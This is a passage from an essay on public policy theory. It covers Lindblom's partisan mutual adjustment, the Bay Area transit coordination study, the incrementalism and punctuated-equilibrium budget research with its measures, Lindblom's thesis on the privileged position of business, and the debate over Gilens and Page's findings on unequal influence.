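Scharpf and Mohr concluded that their results support Lindblom's optimism, under certain conditions. The most important condition is a rule that nobody may make outsiders worse off without their consent. When small coalitions could act freely and outsiders could respond freely, much of the gain disappeared. The players had no central planner, but they needed something to enforce the rule. In the German federal government, one of Scharpf and Mohr's models, the cabinet enforced it by generally declining to act while ministries still disagreed.

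The simulation made coordination harder than it usually is by having every player affect every other, which is seldom true of real agencies. In other ways it made coordination easier. Players reported their losses truthfully and accepted exact compensation, whereas real objectors would often hold out for more. Each player also wanted only to do well for itself, but political parties may want their rivals to do badly. Scharpf and Mohr say that this interferes with bargaining in Germany when different parties control the two chambers of parliament. They did not model situations in which somebody has to lose, where they suspected that a system of vetoes would do worse than letting people act alone.

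### Transit agencies in the San Francisco Bay Area

Many separate agencies have long run the buses, trains and ferries in the San Francisco Bay Area, and critics have long called the system chaotic. In the 1980s a state senator drafted a bill to merge seventeen of the agencies into three or four. Chisholm (1992), in *Coordination Without Hierarchy*, argued that the agencies already coordinated a good deal through personal contacts, favours and unwritten rules, which the critics missed because they looked only at the organisation chart.

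In interviews that averaged about two hours, Chisholm asked transit officials whom they would go to at another agency if they had a problem or needed reliable information. He then interviewed the people they named, and continued until he heard few new names. In most cases he counted a link between two officials only if each named the other.

Two officials, one from the regional railway and one from a bus company, wanted to know whether an express bus could serve the town of Martinez. The official procedure for a new route took about three months, but they borrowed a bus, drove the route themselves to check the hills and stops, and met the town's director of public works the same day. The service was running in less than five weeks.

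In another case, the bus agency Golden Gate wanted to rent some shortened buses from a neighbouring company to use on narrow, winding roads at weekends. It wrote to the responsible official and heard nothing for weeks. A Golden Gate manager then telephoned a different contact, who took the request to the company's general manager. The general manager agreed immediately.

These exchanges are friendly, but Chisholm also found more partisan ones. While the agencies negotiated a discount card for elderly and disabled passengers, one of them quietly began building a coalition against another. An employee of a third agency privately warned the target in time to stop the coalition from forming. An official letter could hardly have carried this warning, because others might have seen it.

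Chisholm attributed this success to the agencies depending on one another less than the critics assumed. Most of the connections that arose naturally, such as passengers changing from a bus to a train, involved only two agencies at a time. The more complicated connections came largely from voluntary schemes and from outside demands, such as competition for grants and the need to follow a regional plan. The large coordination problem therefore consisted mostly of small ones, and he advised using the least machinery that would deal with them.

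Scholz, Berardo and Kile found similar evidence in 22 estuaries where authority was also fragmented. They asked whether organisations struggle to collaborate because they cannot trust one another or because they cannot find the right partners and information. Finding partners and information seemed to be the bigger obstacle, and well-connected organisations collaborated more than those in small, close-knit groups. However, the researchers measured collaboration, which does not necessarily make an estuary cleaner.

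Chisholm's cases show that informal contacts can solve a problem between two agencies, often faster than official channels. They are weaker evidence about problems that involve all the agencies at once, such as setting a common fare. Twenty-seven agencies form 351 pairs, and an informal agreement between any two still leaves passengers needing different tickets for the others. An agency that would lose revenue under a common fare also has a reason to hold out.

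Later complaints were about this kind of problem. The UC ITS policy brief *Organizing and Delivering Public Transit Service in California* describes passengers in the Bay Area and greater Los Angeles who still face different fares, schedules and route maps. In *A Regional Transit Coordinator for the Bay Area*, Tolkoff and Kass (2020) proposed a coordinator to make the many systems work as one network.

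A response on the planning website Planetizen argues, from experience in Germany, Italy, Spain and Phoenix, Arizona, that coordinating separate agencies can work as well as consolidating them. This is compatible with Chisholm's advice to use the least machinery necessary. A regional body could set the fares and draw the map, and leave two officials with a borrowed bus to continue working out the route to Martinez.

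### Many searchers

Partisans can find new policies as well as adjust to those that others propose. Cohen (1981) used an early computer model in *The Power of Parallel Thinking* to show that people with limited abilities could find good policies in a setting far too complex for any of them alone, if they were suitably organised. He also identified conditions under which they failed.

Kollman, Miller and Page (2000), in *Decentralization and the Search for Policy Solutions*, used mathematical and computational models to study federations, whose members can search for policies at the same time, copy one another's discoveries and combine them. They found that the benefits of searching this way rise and then fall as the problem gets harder.

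To see why this could happen, suppose ten provinces each look for a good policy independently, and any of them can copy a success.

| Difficulty | Chance that one province succeeds | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds | Gain from having ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | nearly 100% | 5 points |
| Moderate | 20% | 89% | 69 points |
| Very hard | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 points |

Having more provinces work on a problem helps little if it is so easy that one would probably solve it alone, or so hard that even ten will probably fail. Combining discoveries may also become less useful on hard problems. If one province finds a better way to train jobseekers and another a better way to match them with employers, a third can adopt both. But when every part of a policy affects every other part, two good reforms may work badly together.

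Provinces may also wait for one another to experiment. Callander and Harstad argued that this is especially likely if the provinces want similar things. In a model by the economist Strumpf, a central government innovates more than local governments if the local governments are very similar or very numerous. Local governments may do better when there are several new policies to try.

### Power or reason?

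Lindblom's critics objected that bargaining rewards whoever has the most votes, money or luck. The policy that results may be the one with the most powerful supporters, whatever its merits.

In 1961 Lindblom granted that accidents of position affect how much weight each interest receives, but argued that a central planner's weights are partly arbitrary too, because there is no agreed formula for weighing interests against each other. He expected bargaining to favour values that are widely shared or very strongly held, since groups need allies. He also thought that a democracy sometimes has to make concessions to a group so that it will go on accepting the rules.

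Lindblom admitted that such concessions can turn into "blackmail", and suggested that they perhaps had in the fight against desegregation. White segregationists cared a great deal about keeping black children out of their schools, and they had powerful allies in Congress. A system that responds to intensity and alliances gave them a lot of weight, but this doesn't show that they deserved it.

Lindblom's better reply concerns what he called partisan analysis. People who share power usually have to persuade one another, and persuasion takes research. A senator who wants lower taxes has to find facts that matter to a colleague who wants higher spending, perhaps evidence that a tax cut would increase employment in the colleague's state. In his 1979 article, Lindblom described participants who constantly look for grounds on which their opponents might become allies. People can therefore use analysis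 to exercise power without first agreeing on goals.

This is a realistic account of much policy research. It also explains how biased studies can be useful, since the colleague can ask an opponent of the tax cut for evidence. But that works only if the opponent can afford to do the research and the colleague can tell a good study from a bad one. There are also facts that no partisan wants to bring up. For example, if the army and the navy have both underestimated the cost of their new weapons, neither gains by raising the subject.

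Power also determines who needs to be persuaded. Lindblom later concluded that business has an advantage here that no other group can match, and some people affected by a policy have no one to speak for them. Scharpf and Mohr's coalitions had to learn how their plans would harm outsiders because the outsiders could refuse, but a coalition that can outvote outsiders has much less reason to find out.

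## Does public policy really change in small steps?

Bargaining among partisans can produce a small policy change, a large one or none, so Lindblom's theory of bargaining does not predict how large most changes are. Researchers have to measure their size, and they have mostly done so with budgets, which governments pass every year and record in numbers.

### Simple rules for 56 agencies

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky studied how officials put the US federal budget together. His book *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964) treated budgeting as a political process rather than an economic calculation, according to a summary in Contemporary Thinkers' *Aaron Wildavsky*. Officials took last year's budget as a base and argued about how much to add, seldom asking whether a programme should exist. Agencies asked for more than they needed because they expected cuts from Congress,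 which made those cuts because it expected inflated requests.

Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky (1966) turned this into equations in *A Theory of the Budgetary Process* and compared them with the requests and appropriations of 56 non-defence agencies from 1947 to 1963. The simplest version has two rules:

request = a × last year's appropriation

appropriation = b × this year's request

Suppose a is 1.10 and b is 0.95. An agency that received $100 million last year asks for $110 million and gets $104.5 million. Its appropriation grows by 4.5 per cent every year and reaches about $155 million after ten years, without anyone having to review what the agency does with the money.

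Equations of this kind matched the agencies' totals closely, but this is less impressive than it sounds because a growing budget is easy to predict roughly. Suppose an agency's appropriation averaged $100 million over the period, with a standard deviation of $50 million, and the rule typically missed by $10 million. The usual measure of fit would be 1 − 10²/50² = 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Yet the typical miss would be more than twice the yearly increase the rule was supposed to explain. Anderson and Harbridge's *Incrementalism in Appropriations* also cites work from 1974 showing that even random data can look incremental.

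The rules also changed over time. Jones, Baumgartner and True (2002) note in *Policy Macropunctuations* that the 1966 model allowed for shifts from one budget period to another. The equations describe each period well but do not explain why one ended and the next began.

### What the totals hide

Suppose an agency spends $50 million on each of two programmes. The next year it spends $70 million on one and $34.5 million on the other. The agency's total spending has grown by only 4.5 per cent, but spending on one programme has grown by 40 per cent and spending on the other has fallen by 31 per cent.

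Natchez and Bupp (1973), in *Policy and Priority in the Budgetary Process*, thought earlier researchers had missed a lot of conflict in this way. Agency totals are steady largely because the government's administrative structure is steady. Natchez and Bupp found programmes competing hard for money inside the Atomic Energy Commission.

Anderson and Harbridge later examined all domestic discretionary spending from 1955 to 2002. This category excludes defence and programmes such as Social Security, where a formula sets the spending. They adjusted for inflation and compared four levels of detail, from subaccounts, such as the one for international forestry, to whole appropriations bills.

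| Level | Changes of 10% or less | Changes of more than 50% | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subaccount | 47% | 24% | 11.2% |
| Subfunction (a category of purpose) | 48% | 14% | 10.4% |
| Agency | 54% | 13% | 9.2% |
| Appropriations bill | 41% | 26% | 14.7% |

Budgets look steadiest at the agency level, which most earlier researchers had used. Adding budgets together does not always smooth out the changes, since totals for whole bills changed more than agency budgets did.

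Anderson and Harbridge concluded that small changes are a poor description of the federal budget. Wildavsky had reported fairly similar numbers in 1964 but took them as a sign of incrementalism. In his figures for 37 domestic agencies over 12 years, just over half of the yearly changes were 10 per cent or less.

Part of the dispute is about what "incremental" means. Anderson and Harbridge found that researchers' definitions of a small change ranged from 2 to 30 per cent, and that none of them said how many changes had to be small for a budget to count as incremental. In *On Change*, Dempster and Wildavsky looked for regularity instead of size. Berry (1990), in *The Confusing Case of Budgetary Incrementalism*, complained that the concept had acquired too many meanings. If the definition can be changed to fit almost any set of numbers, calling a budget incremental is not much use as a description.

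### Attention, images and venues

This dispute led to a theory that allows for both small and large changes. The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set it out in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They called it punctuated equilibrium, a pattern in which policy stays nearly stable for long periods and then changes a great deal at once. In *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change*, Shockley explains that the idea comes from palaeobiology, where Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould had proposed in 1972 that species change in a similar way.

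The theory starts from limited attention. A legislature can seriously debate only a few issues at once, so it leaves the rest to specialists, who mostly make small adjustments. Problems build up on the issues that nobody else is watching. When one of these issues finally gets attention, policymakers may overreact because they are responding to years of neglected problems at once.

Baumgartner and Jones used two further ideas to explain when attention moves. A *policy image* is how people commonly understand and feel about an issue. A *venue* is an institution with the authority to decide on the issue, such as a court or a congressional committee. People losing in one venue can try to change the issue's image, and the new image may interest a different venue. If that venue takes up the issue, the new image spreads further.

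Civilian nuclear power in the United States is their best-known case. In the 1950s Americans mostly associated it with cheap electricity and scientific progress. Congress left the subject to one joint committee and to the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power as well as regulating its safety. In the late 1960s scientists and local residents began to question its safety, and press coverage became more critical. Opponents took their case to the courts, state governments and other committees of Congress, where the industry had less support. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave safety regulation to a separate body.

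Electricity companies eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and they ordered no more for decades. The orders had stopped before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for this.

A rival explanation is economic. Reactors became much more expensive to build in the 1970s, and demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil shock. Companies also cancelled coal-fired plants, which a change in the image of nuclear power cannot explain. But the two explanations overlap, because new safety rules and lawsuits helped make reactors expensive.

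The quiet periods can matter as much as the sudden changes. Segal and Baumgartner (2024) illustrate this in *How budgets change* with an example from Dan Carpenter's history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress gave the agency major new powers in 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about a hundred people, and again in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. Between the two laws, the agency spent more than a decade building its expertise and developing the scientific case for a stronger kind of regulation, so the ideas were ready when the thalidomide disaster created an opening for them.

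### Friction

Limited attention is one reason governments respond late. Another is that decisions are hard to make because many people have to agree on them. Baumgartner, Jones and their co-authors call this difficulty friction and compare its effect to an earthquake. Pressure on two tectonic plates builds steadily, but friction holds them in place until the pressure overcomes it, and then they move all at once.

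Suppose a problem grows by one point a year, and a government could match it by raising spending by one point a year. But passing a new law takes so much effort that the government acts only when spending is five points behind. Spending then stays flat for four years and rises by five points in the fifth, and the cycle starts again. Policy jumps even though the problem grows steadily. Over five years, spending rises as much as it would have with yearly increases, but on average it ends the year two points behind.

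To look for this pattern, researchers plot thousands of yearly changes on one graph. They argue that if governments responded in proportion to their problems, the changes should form roughly a bell curve, because thousands of largely independent problems get better or worse each year. Friction should produce more tiny changes than a bell curve has, fewer moderate ones, and more very large ones. The graph would then have a high peak in the middle and unusually thick, or "fat", ends.

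Kurtosis measures this shape. It rises as more of the changes fall either close to the average or very far from it, compared with a bell curve of the same spread. Researchers often prefer L-kurtosis because a single extreme year affects it less. L-kurtosis is about 0.12 for a bell curve and cannot exceed 1.

Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, calculated it for 32 kinds of political activity in three countries. For laws, they measured how each topic's share changed from year to year. If health went from 4 to 6 per cent of new laws, for example, that counted as a 50 per cent increase. These are some of the L-kurtosis values:

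| | United States | Denmark | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 0.22 to 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Laws or bills | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Budgets | 0.48 to 0.54 | 0.43 to 0.49 | 0.64 |

All 32 values were higher than a bell curve's, and budgets had the highest value in every country. Baumgartner and colleagues concluded that changes are more sudden where decisions are harder to make, with elections and news coverage at the easy end, bills and hearings in the middle, and budgets at the hard end.

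The evidence is much stronger for the last step than for the first. In the United States, the four series on elections and news coverage have an average L-kurtosis of about 0.26, and so do the seven on bills, hearings, executive orders and laws. Executive orders and laws each have a value of 0.25, even though a president can issue an order with one signature and a law normally needs both chambers of Congress as well. Budgets clearly stand out, but that could reflect how much amounts of money can change, as well as friction. A budget can grow twentyfold, for instance, while the vote share of a party that already has 40 per cent cannot.

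### Do fat tails prove that governments respond badly?

*Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* (2019) raises a more basic problem. Fat tails are evidence of friction only if the problems governments face follow a bell curve themselves, which requires, among other things, that turbulence doesn't vary much from year to year.

Suppose that the yearly changes in a government's problems follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 3 per cent in nine years out of ten and 30 per cent in the tenth, when there is a war or a slump. The government responds to every change exactly in proportion. Its combined decisions would still have a kurtosis of about 25 on the ordinary measure, compared with 3 for a bell curve. Someone who saw only the decisions might conclude that the government had ignored its problems for nine years and overreacted in the tenth.

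Baumgartner and colleagues partly answered this objection. Budgets, laws and news coverage in one country respond to the same social problems, so differences in those problems cannot easily explain why budgets are more punctuated than the other two. This supports comparing budgets with other activities, but it does not show how much of the high kurtosis of budgets comes from a slow government and how much from a turbulent world.

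Researchers also disagree about the best measure. Fernández-i-Marín (2019), in *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change*, found the way kurtosis is usually used imprecise and partly based on misinterpretation. Kaplaner and Steinebach, in *Why We Should Use the Gini Coefficient to Assess Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, would replace it with the Gini coefficient, which is best known as a measure of income inequality. The coefficient would be low if every year contributed about the same amount of policy change and high if a few years contributed most of it. Workman (2024) accepts that L-kurtosis is comparable across institutions and countries, but reports much debate about whether it fits what the theory is about.

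Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) covered more countries in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*. They found that budget changes in many Western democracies followed a power function, in which large changes become rarer at a steady rate. If changes above 20 per cent are a quarter as common as changes above 10 per cent, then changes above 40 per cent are a quarter as common as changes above 20 per cent. With a bell curve, large changes would become rare much faster. The pattern appeared in both presidential and parliamentary systems. Increases were usually more punctuated than cuts, and local budgets were less punctuated than national ones.

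Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), two of whom worked on that study, later became more cautious about the method. They warned in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* that the usual graphs can mislead people into seeing a power function. Very large budget changes are still more common than a bell curve would predict, whether or not they follow that exact formula.

The finding about local budgets fits a study of Texas school districts that Anderson and Harbridge describe. The study counted budget changes between −2 and +10 per cent as small. About 60 per cent of changes were small, 37 per cent were medium and fewer than 2 per cent were large, so the researchers concluded that these budgets were incremental. Some governments apparently move mostly in small steps, even if national governments often do not.

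### Speed is step size times frequency

Critics often accused Lindblom of defending the status quo, because small steps seemed too slow for serious problems. In his 1979 article he replied that the speed of change depends on how often a government acts as well as on how far it moves each time. A programme that grows by 5 per cent a year will be 2.65 times its original size after 20 years, while one that grows only once in that time, by 50 per cent, will be 1.5 times its original size.

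Small annual changes can add up to a large one. Segal and Baumgartner report that the budget of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, rose from $19 billion in 1967 to almost $500 billion in 2014, adjusted for inflation. That is an average of about 7 per cent a year, which most researchers would call a small change. However, Medicare grew largely because the population aged and treatment became more expensive. Congress did not have to approve each increase, so this growth is not evidence that legislators can agree on small changes every year.

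Sudden increases can also be less impressive than they look. The housing assistance budget went from $7.5 billion to $147 billion in 1974 and 1975. Part of that jump was probably accounting, because a new law committed the government to paying rent subsidies for many years ahead. Another study, of more than 1,000 Texas school districts, found that many sudden changes were immediately offset by changes in the opposite direction. *The Tortoise or the Hare* (Breunig and Koski, 2012) compared American state budgets and found that more punctuated budgets grew less in the long run.

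Segal and Baumgartner directly tested whether small changes accumulate, using 3,699 yearly changes in 60 categories of the US federal budget between 1947 and 2014. They defined a trend as at least four years of movement in the same direction, ignoring a reversal if the next year more than made up for it. About 65 per cent of the changes belonged to such trends. In growing trends, the median yearly change was 6.8 per cent, compared with 12.1 per cent in shorter runs of growth. But because the trends lasted longer, their median total increase was 112 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the shorter runs.

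This supports Lindblom's arithmetic, but it does not mean that trends are smooth. The L-kurtosis of yearly changes was almost the same inside trends (0.58) as outside them (0.57). Six of the 202 growing trends accounted for half of the total percentage growth, and each contained at least one very large jump. Spending on space flight, for example, grew from $370 million in 1955 to $28 billion in 1965, an average of 54 per cent a year. The most dramatic growth in the federal budget came from large steps in quick succession.

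### Veto powers

Lindblom blamed the frequent slowness of politics on veto powers rather than on small steps. Many different people and institutions can each block a change, and in the United States these include both chambers of Congress, the president and the courts. He argued that veto powers would hinder drastic proposals more than small ones, because drastic proposals stir up more opposition.

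Suppose six institutions must all approve a reform, and each decides independently. If each has an 80 per cent chance of accepting a small reform, it has a 26 per cent chance of passing. If each has a 50 per cent chance of accepting a reform ten times as large, it has only a 1.6 per cent chance. Counting the small reform as one unit of progress, proposing it every year yields an average of 0.26 units a year, against 0.16 for the larger one. Removing three of the six vetoes would raise the small reform's chance to 51 per cent, so it would speed up reform more than switching to bolder proposals.

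The answer depends on how many small reforms the large one is worth. If it were worth 20, proposing it every year would be slightly better on average. Lindblom is right that step size and veto powers are separate causes of delay, but that doesn't mean small steps are always the quickest way through a system of vetoes.

The comparison between countries also suggests that removing vetoes would not by itself make policy change smoothly. Denmark has a single parliamentary chamber, while the American system was designed to make change difficult, but their budgets have similar L-kurtosis. This does not directly test Lindblom's claim, since L-kurtosis measures how uneven change is, not how fast it is.

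Dictators usually face fewer formal vetoes than elected leaders, but they may also hear less about what is going wrong. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgeting in Authoritarian and Democratic Brazil*, Rey, Epp and Baumgartner (2015) found that Brazilian budgets became modestly less punctuated after the transition to democracy, which they attributed partly to a democracy's greater ability to process information. Having many decision-makers can also give reformers more chances. Opponents of nuclear power made progress partly because they could turn to courts and states when the joint committee would not listen.

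Congress may have become less incremental. Lewallen (2024), in *The decline of incrementalism in U.S. lawmaking*, argues that changes in the 1990s helped majority-party leaders enact their agenda, but also brought more partisanship into the specialist groups that had produced small, routine changes. Giving leaders more power to pass large bills can therefore make small corrections harder.

### What sudden shifts do to the case for small steps

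Incrementalism describes policy change in a typical year moderately well, but it fails as a general law because very large changes are too common and sometimes matter more than decades of small ones. Punctuated equilibrium is the better description because it includes both the quiet periods and the jumps, although its supporters have not shown how much of this unevenness comes from governments rather than from events.

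The evidence on attention also weakens the case for incrementalism as advice. Lindblom expected policymakers to take a small step, look at the results and correct their mistakes. An agency whose budget grows by 4.5 per cent a year under a fixed rule is taking small steps, but there may be nobody looking at the results. Watchdogs may complain about a neglected value for years before anyone with power listens. In such cases, small changes are a sign that policymakers are not paying attention, and mistakes accumulate much as they would if policy did not change at all.

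None of this makes sudden change a better method. A government that puts off a problem until a crisis often has to make a large change that it poorly understands, a situation for which Braybrooke and Lindblom had no method. Adjusting earlier might avoid this. Segal and Baumgartner cite a comparison of farm policy in the 1990s, in which the European Union reformed its system of state support gradually and kept it, while the United States left its system largely alone until Congress overturned it. Two cases are weak evidence, especially as Congress restored much of the old support in 2002.

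A government could force itself to review a policy more often by giving laws an expiry date. This is risky where many people or bodies hold vetoes, because a single opponent may be able to end a good programme by blocking its renewal. A scheduled review that leaves the law in force is safer, but easier for officials to ignore. Reformers who cannot get regular reviews can still work out their proposals and test them on a small scale before the next sudden chance for change, so that legislators in a hurry have something better to adopt than the first idea that comes up.

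## Why did Lindblom conclude that business holds a privileged position?

Officials may never attempt even a well-prepared reform if they expect firms to respond by investing less. This problem is central to *Politics and Markets* (1977), where Lindblom called it the privileged position of business. He meant that governments must satisfy firms' demands because they depend on firms to invest, employ and produce. He no longer accepted the pluralist view that business was one interest group among many.

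### Influence without lobbying

Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, reconstructs the book's argument, which has four main steps:

1. In a market economy, companies perform public tasks. They decide where to build factories, which technology to use and how many people to hire. Consumers can refuse to buy a car, but they have no say in where the company makes it.
2. A government can forbid a company to do something, but it can't order the company to invest. It has to offer inducements, such as tax breaks, roads, research money or protection from imports.
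3. Voters blame the government when companies perform these tasks badly. High unemployment can cost ministers their jobs.
4. Officials therefore look after business without waiting for anyone to ask. As Lindblom wrote of such an official, "He does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so."

Blokland's example is Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, a German state of about 2.5 million people that many residents had left after reunification. Tesla planned to start with 12,000 jobs, and other German states wanted the factory too. Brandenburg's leaders were Social Democrats, whose party grew out of the labour movement, but they welcomed Elon Musk warmly. The project required new zoning plans, a water supply in one of Germany's driest regions and a railway station two kilometres from the old one. Lindblom also expected firms to get a great deal but not always their way, and Tesla did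 not get everything it wanted. Residents and environmental groups used legal procedures against the project, and the factory opened in March 2022 instead of July 2021.

In *The Market as Prison* (1982), Lindblom stressed that the punishment for displeasing business is automatic. Suppose a factory owner earns 8 per cent on new machinery and could earn 6 per cent on government bonds. A new pollution rule cuts the return on machinery to 5 per cent, so the owner buys bonds instead. If thousands of owners do the same, unemployment rises, although none of them meant to punish the government. Unlike teachers who strike over a law they dislike, investors don't need to organise to have this effect.

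Officials have to act on what they expect investors to do, and they may be wrong. If the return on machinery would fall only to 7 per cent, the owner would still buy it but might tell the government that they wouldn't. An exaggerated warning can influence officials as much as a true one until somebody tests it.

### Money, opinion and grand issues

Business also does well in ordinary politics because companies have money for campaigns and lobbying, staff who can do political work and easy access to officials. Lindblom thought no other group could match these advantages, but they are a separate source of power. Brandenburg would be just as eager for a factory if all corporate donations were banned, and a retired billionaire can give millions to candidates without employing anybody.

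Lindblom also suspected that business shapes what voters want. A small example is the advertisement that Mobil bought in *The New York Times* in 1978 to criticise the book. Lindblom asked the newspaper for space to reply. According to Blokland, it told him he would have to buy an advertisement too, and he couldn't afford one.

Lindblom was most concerned about grand issues, his term for questions about the basic structure of economic and political life, such as the distribution of wealth and the powers of corporations. Politicians avoid these issues partly because raising them might frighten investors. He thought voters rarely raise them either, because they grow up hearing that private enterprise and democracy depend on each other. People who hope to rise in society also have a reason to adopt the opinions of those at the top. Voters then judge new proposals against existing institutions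 and seldom judge the institutions themselves. If so, voters' control over business is partly circular, because business has helped to form the wishes that are supposed to control it.

The weakest part of Lindblom's argument is the claim that business shapes what voters want. He pointed out that attitudes to sex, marriage and dress had changed a great deal, while few voters anywhere demanded much more equality or central planning. But voters may have considered central planning and decided that it works badly, as Lindblom himself had. The lack of demand fits either explanation. To tell them apart, researchers would need to compare people who had heard different messages about business. Lindblom agreed that the subject needed much more study.

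The four steps do not depend on any of this. Even if most voters wanted a wealth tax, officials might reject it for fear of losing investment.

### What was left of his pluralism

In 1959, Lindblom argued that nearly every important value has a watchdog. He later thought that business, unlike other participants, bargains both as an interest group and as a partner whose cooperation the government needs. He also considered business the most important of the many veto powers that slow American policy. In his 1979 article, he therefore defended partisan mutual adjustment mainly for ordinary issues and accepted that it works poorly or not at all on grand issues.

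Lindblom's case against comprehensive planning still held, because even a planner free of business influence can't trace every consequence of a policy. He also continued to admire markets, which he separated from private enterprise. He described a system in which the government buys finished goods from competing firms and resells them to consumers. If officials wanted fewer large cars on the road, they would order fewer and charge more for them. Firms would still respond to prices, but those prices would reflect public decisions.

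He offered this as an option but did not campaign for it. A 1978 review in The New York Review of Books described him as a defender of liberal democracy who hinted at a kind of market socialism with worker control but was reluctant to say what should be done. His own theory made it hard to decide what should be done. A system that can change only by small steps might slowly reduce the privileges of business, and in 1977 Lindblom thought this was already happening. Blokland observes that deregulation and privatisation reversed the trend soon afterwards.

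### Business power rises and falls

The political scientist David Vogel objected that a permanent advantage can't explain why business sometimes loses badly. According to the Kirkus Reviews (1989) notice of his book *Fluctuating Fortunes*, activists pushed major laws on clean air, clean water and workplace safety through Congress during and just after the boom of the 1960s. Business was most vulnerable under Richard Nixon, a Republican. It regained influence during the stagnation that followed the 1973 oil embargo, when the Carter and Reagan administrations softened environmental and car safety rules to help struggling industries.

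This pattern refutes the idea that business always dominates, but it fits Lindblom's mechanism quite well. Officials who fear unemployment should be bolder in a boom, when a few lost factories matter less. The timing fits the mechanism less well, because Vogel's earlier article, *The Power of Business in America* (1983), puts the low point of business influence in the recession of 1974–75, when fear of unemployment should have been strongest. The article notes that this was soon after the embargo and Nixon's resignation. Companies then set up campaign funds and hired many more lobbyists, so organisation probably explains some of the later recovery in business influence.

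Business is also often divided. Ethanol makers and oil refiners, for example, wanted opposite rules for American petrol, and the government couldn't satisfy both.

Other critics thought Lindblom had generalised from the United States. Cedric Sandford wrote in 1979 that British unions seemed to have as much control over output and employment as business did. Lindblom's answer in the book was that strong unions might be the reason for Britain's slow growth. If so, a market economy might not work at all unless business had disproportionate influence. Blokland thinks later events proved Lindblom right, since Margaret Thatcher's government broke the unions' power after 1979.

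This answer makes the thesis difficult to test. If business wins, that supports the thesis, and if it loses and the economy slows, that shows why governments usually let it win. A country where business often loses and the economy thrives would count against the thesis. Denmark collects well over 40 per cent of its national income in taxes and is one of the richest countries. But its tax rate on company profits is 22 per cent, close to the average for rich countries, so Danish governments may also be careful with investors.

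### Can a government tax capital without losing investment?

In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) used a formal model to examine whether governments have to protect the owners of capital. They found that, with the right taxes and transfers in place, private investment can continue under almost any division of consumption between workers and owners.

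For example, suppose a company has $100 of profit, which its owner can either take out and spend now or invest and turn into $110 next year, and the government taxes whatever owners take out at 50 per cent.

| | Owner takes the money now | Owner invests and takes it next year | Gain from investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $100 | $110 | 10% |
| Tax in force both years | $50 | $55 | 10% |
| Tax starts next year | $100 | $55 | −45% |

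A tax that takes half of the owner's money leaves the gain from investing unchanged once it is in force, but if everyone expects the tax next year, the owner has a strong reason to take the money out now. Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded more generally that some redistributive policies reduce investment while people are waiting for them, even though they would not reduce it once in place.

Governments are therefore less constrained than Lindblom thought, but reform is still dangerous for them. Democracies usually debate a tax for months before they adopt it, and an election may fall during the slump. In the example, the government could avoid the slump by applying the tax from the day of the announcement. The owner could still escape the tax by investing abroad if other countries offered 10 per cent without it.

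### Whose wishes does policy follow?

The best-known attempt to measure unequal influence in the United States is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002, and recorded whether each change happened within four years. They compared the outcomes with the wishes of people in the middle of the income distribution, people richer than 90 per cent of Americans, and organised interest groups.

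Bashir (2015) reprints the main results. A higher number means that the chance of a policy change rose more steeply with that group's support.

| Whose wishes | Each group tested alone | All three tested together |
|---|---|---|
| People with average incomes | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| People with high incomes | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page found that average citizens seem to influence policy when tested alone, but that this influence almost disappears once economic elites and organized interest groups are included. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and newspapers announced that the United States was an oligarchy.

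Bashir doubted that the method could support this conclusion, because people with average and high incomes mostly want the same things, and only the few cases where they disagree can show whose preferences matter more. Bashir simulated data in which average citizens had real influence (a true value of about 0.4), but the method still estimated almost none in more than a fifth of the trials. Gilens (2016) replied that the original margins of error were sound and that the simulation was flawed.

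Bashir also counted who won on the 185 questions where the two groups were on opposite sides, and found that people with average incomes got their way 47 per cent of the time. Washington Monthly's *To Influence Policy You Have to Be More Than Rich* (2016) reports a similar finding by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, that the rich and the middle agreed on more than 90 per cent of issues and the rich won only a little more often on the rest.

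These counts probably overstate the influence of people with average incomes. Because 67 per cent of the proposed changes failed, a group that opposed every one would have won that often without any influence. When the two groups disagreed, people with average incomes were more likely to prefer the status quo, so some of their victories probably came from inertia.

Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up roughly where it would if politicians followed the middle class and ignored the affluent, even when the two groups support a policy to different degrees. Gilens (2015) replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that people can get the policies they want without having influenced them.

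A newer criticism concerns a statistical trap called Simpson's paradox. Suppose there are four proposals:

| | Support among the poor | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|
| The affluent like it more than the poor do | 20% | 40% |
| The affluent like it more than the poor do | 40% | 50% |
| The poor like it more than the affluent do | 60% | 35% |
| The poor like it more than the affluent do | 80% | 45% |

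Within each pair, 20 more points of support among the poor raise the chance of success by 10 points. But the best straight line through all four proposals is flat, which wrongly suggests that the wishes of the poor make no difference. The data journalist G. Elliott Morris reports that Gilens's analysis of disagreements between rich and poor has this flaw. The affluent still have an advantage in this example, because the proposals they favour do better than the low support among the poor would suggest. *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens"?* (2026) points out that Enns and co-authors found such an advantage in real data.

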